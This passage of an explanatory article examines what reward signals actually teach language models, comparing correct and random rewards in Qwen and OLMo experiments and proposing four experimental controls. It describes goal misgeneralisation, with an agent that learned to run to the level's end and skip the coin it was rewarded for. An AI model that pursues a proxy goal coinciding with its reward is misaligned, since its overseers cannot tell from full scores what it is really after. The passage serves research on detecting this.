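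Wu and colleagues used pass@16 as a rough ceiling for the untrained model on MATH-500. On the new arithmetic problems, where close answers could earn partial credit, they used the best score among 16 attempts instead. Qwen's average score after training exceeded that best-of-16 score with correct rewards but not with random ones. This is some of the best evidence here that a correct reward can do more than make existing successes more frequent.

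Failing all 16 attempts doesn't prove that the ability was new. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 16 about 98% of the time, so the test would usually miss an ability that rare. The test can also detect an ability the model lacks, because 16 guesses at a question with only a few plausible answers may include the right one without any reasoning.

Changes in how a model answers can also suggest what the reward taught. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards at first made the model use code more often, as random rewards did. Later, the share of answers with code fell, while the accuracy of answers without code improved. The model trained on correct rewards was therefore getting better at something that random rewards had not strengthened.

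The line between eliciting an ability and teaching one may not be sharp. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints that both initially solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. Earlier training had evidently prepared the second one better, in a way that its initial score didn't show. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. An early checkpoint, which had seen less than 1% as much text, gained 0.4 points on average from correct rewards. The correct rewards clearly taught something, but only to a model with the right preparation.

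### A full score with the wrong goal

A control run with random rewards can show that the real reward caused a gain, but not what the system learned to pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to coincide with the reward during training. Turner's robot would be an example if it learned to reach red objects because the only rewarded goal was red.

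In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in a simple video game where the only reward came from a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had required the same actions during training, so a full score was equally good evidence that the agent had learned either goal.

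The delivery robot poses the same problem after training on Version 3. It always takes route C and earns the maximum of 2 points, but several learned goals would produce that choice. To tell them apart, the household has to create situations in which those goals would lead to different routes. It could remove the vase, for example, or open a fourth, quiet route D that takes 10 steps.

| Possible learned goal | Original house | Vase removed | Route D added |
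|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the most points under Version 3 | C | A | C |
| Take the longest route | C | C | D |
| Avoid the squares where the vase and the bedroom are | C | C | C or D |

More deliveries in the original house would never separate these goals. Removing the vase singles out the first goal, because route A now returns 6 points and route C still returns 2. The second change can separate the other two only if the robot picks route C, since route D fits both. The test is fair only if the robot can see that the vase is gone. Stumbling in the changed house would show that the robot lacks skill rather than that it has the wrong goal.

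Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank when they placed the coin elsewhere in some training levels. Trainers can break up any coincidence they notice in the same way. They then need to test with a different coincidence, because behaviour that training has corrected directly is weaker evidence about the goal behind it.

### A minimum set of controls

Suppose a team reports that its model's score rose from 50% to 75% during training and claims that the reward taught the model to reason. A reader would have to rule out at least four other explanations before accepting that claim, and each needs its own control.

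| Control | What the team compares | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | The starting and final policies, without exploration and with a good prompt for each | Less exploration or a better fit to the prompt |
| Random reward | Training on the real reward and on coin tosses | Habits that training strengthens whatever the reward |
| Fresh tasks | The same policies on problems written after the model's training data, including some where plausible goals conflict | Remembered answers or a goal that merely coincided with the reward |
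| Second model family | The whole comparison, repeated with a model that has a different training history | A peculiarity of the first model |

None of the four controls can replace another. The gain from random rewards on MATH-500 survived in the finished model, so freezing the policy would not have exposed it. Comparing the real reward with a random one doesn't reveal contamination, because the real reward could do better by bringing out more remembered answers. Fresh tasks rule out remembered answers but not habits the model already had, as the OLMo runs on new arithmetic problems showed. A result that passes all three of these tests may still depend on one developer's training data.

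The second family matters for much of the recent research on rewards. Mahmoud, Yang, Li and their colleagues all trained Qwen models in the rubric experiments described earlier, but they used open-ended answers, where memorising a final number would help little. Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods that need few or no correct answers, and both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

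Five runs for each of two rewards in two model families make 20 training runs. If half of all runs succeed, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. If only one in ten succeeds, a 97% chance takes about 33 runs. The frozen and fresh tests need no further training, so a team with a small budget should start with them. If the untrained model with a better prompt already scores 70% on the old problems, and the trained model does no better than the untrained one on new problems, the team can tell what the reward taught without any control runs.
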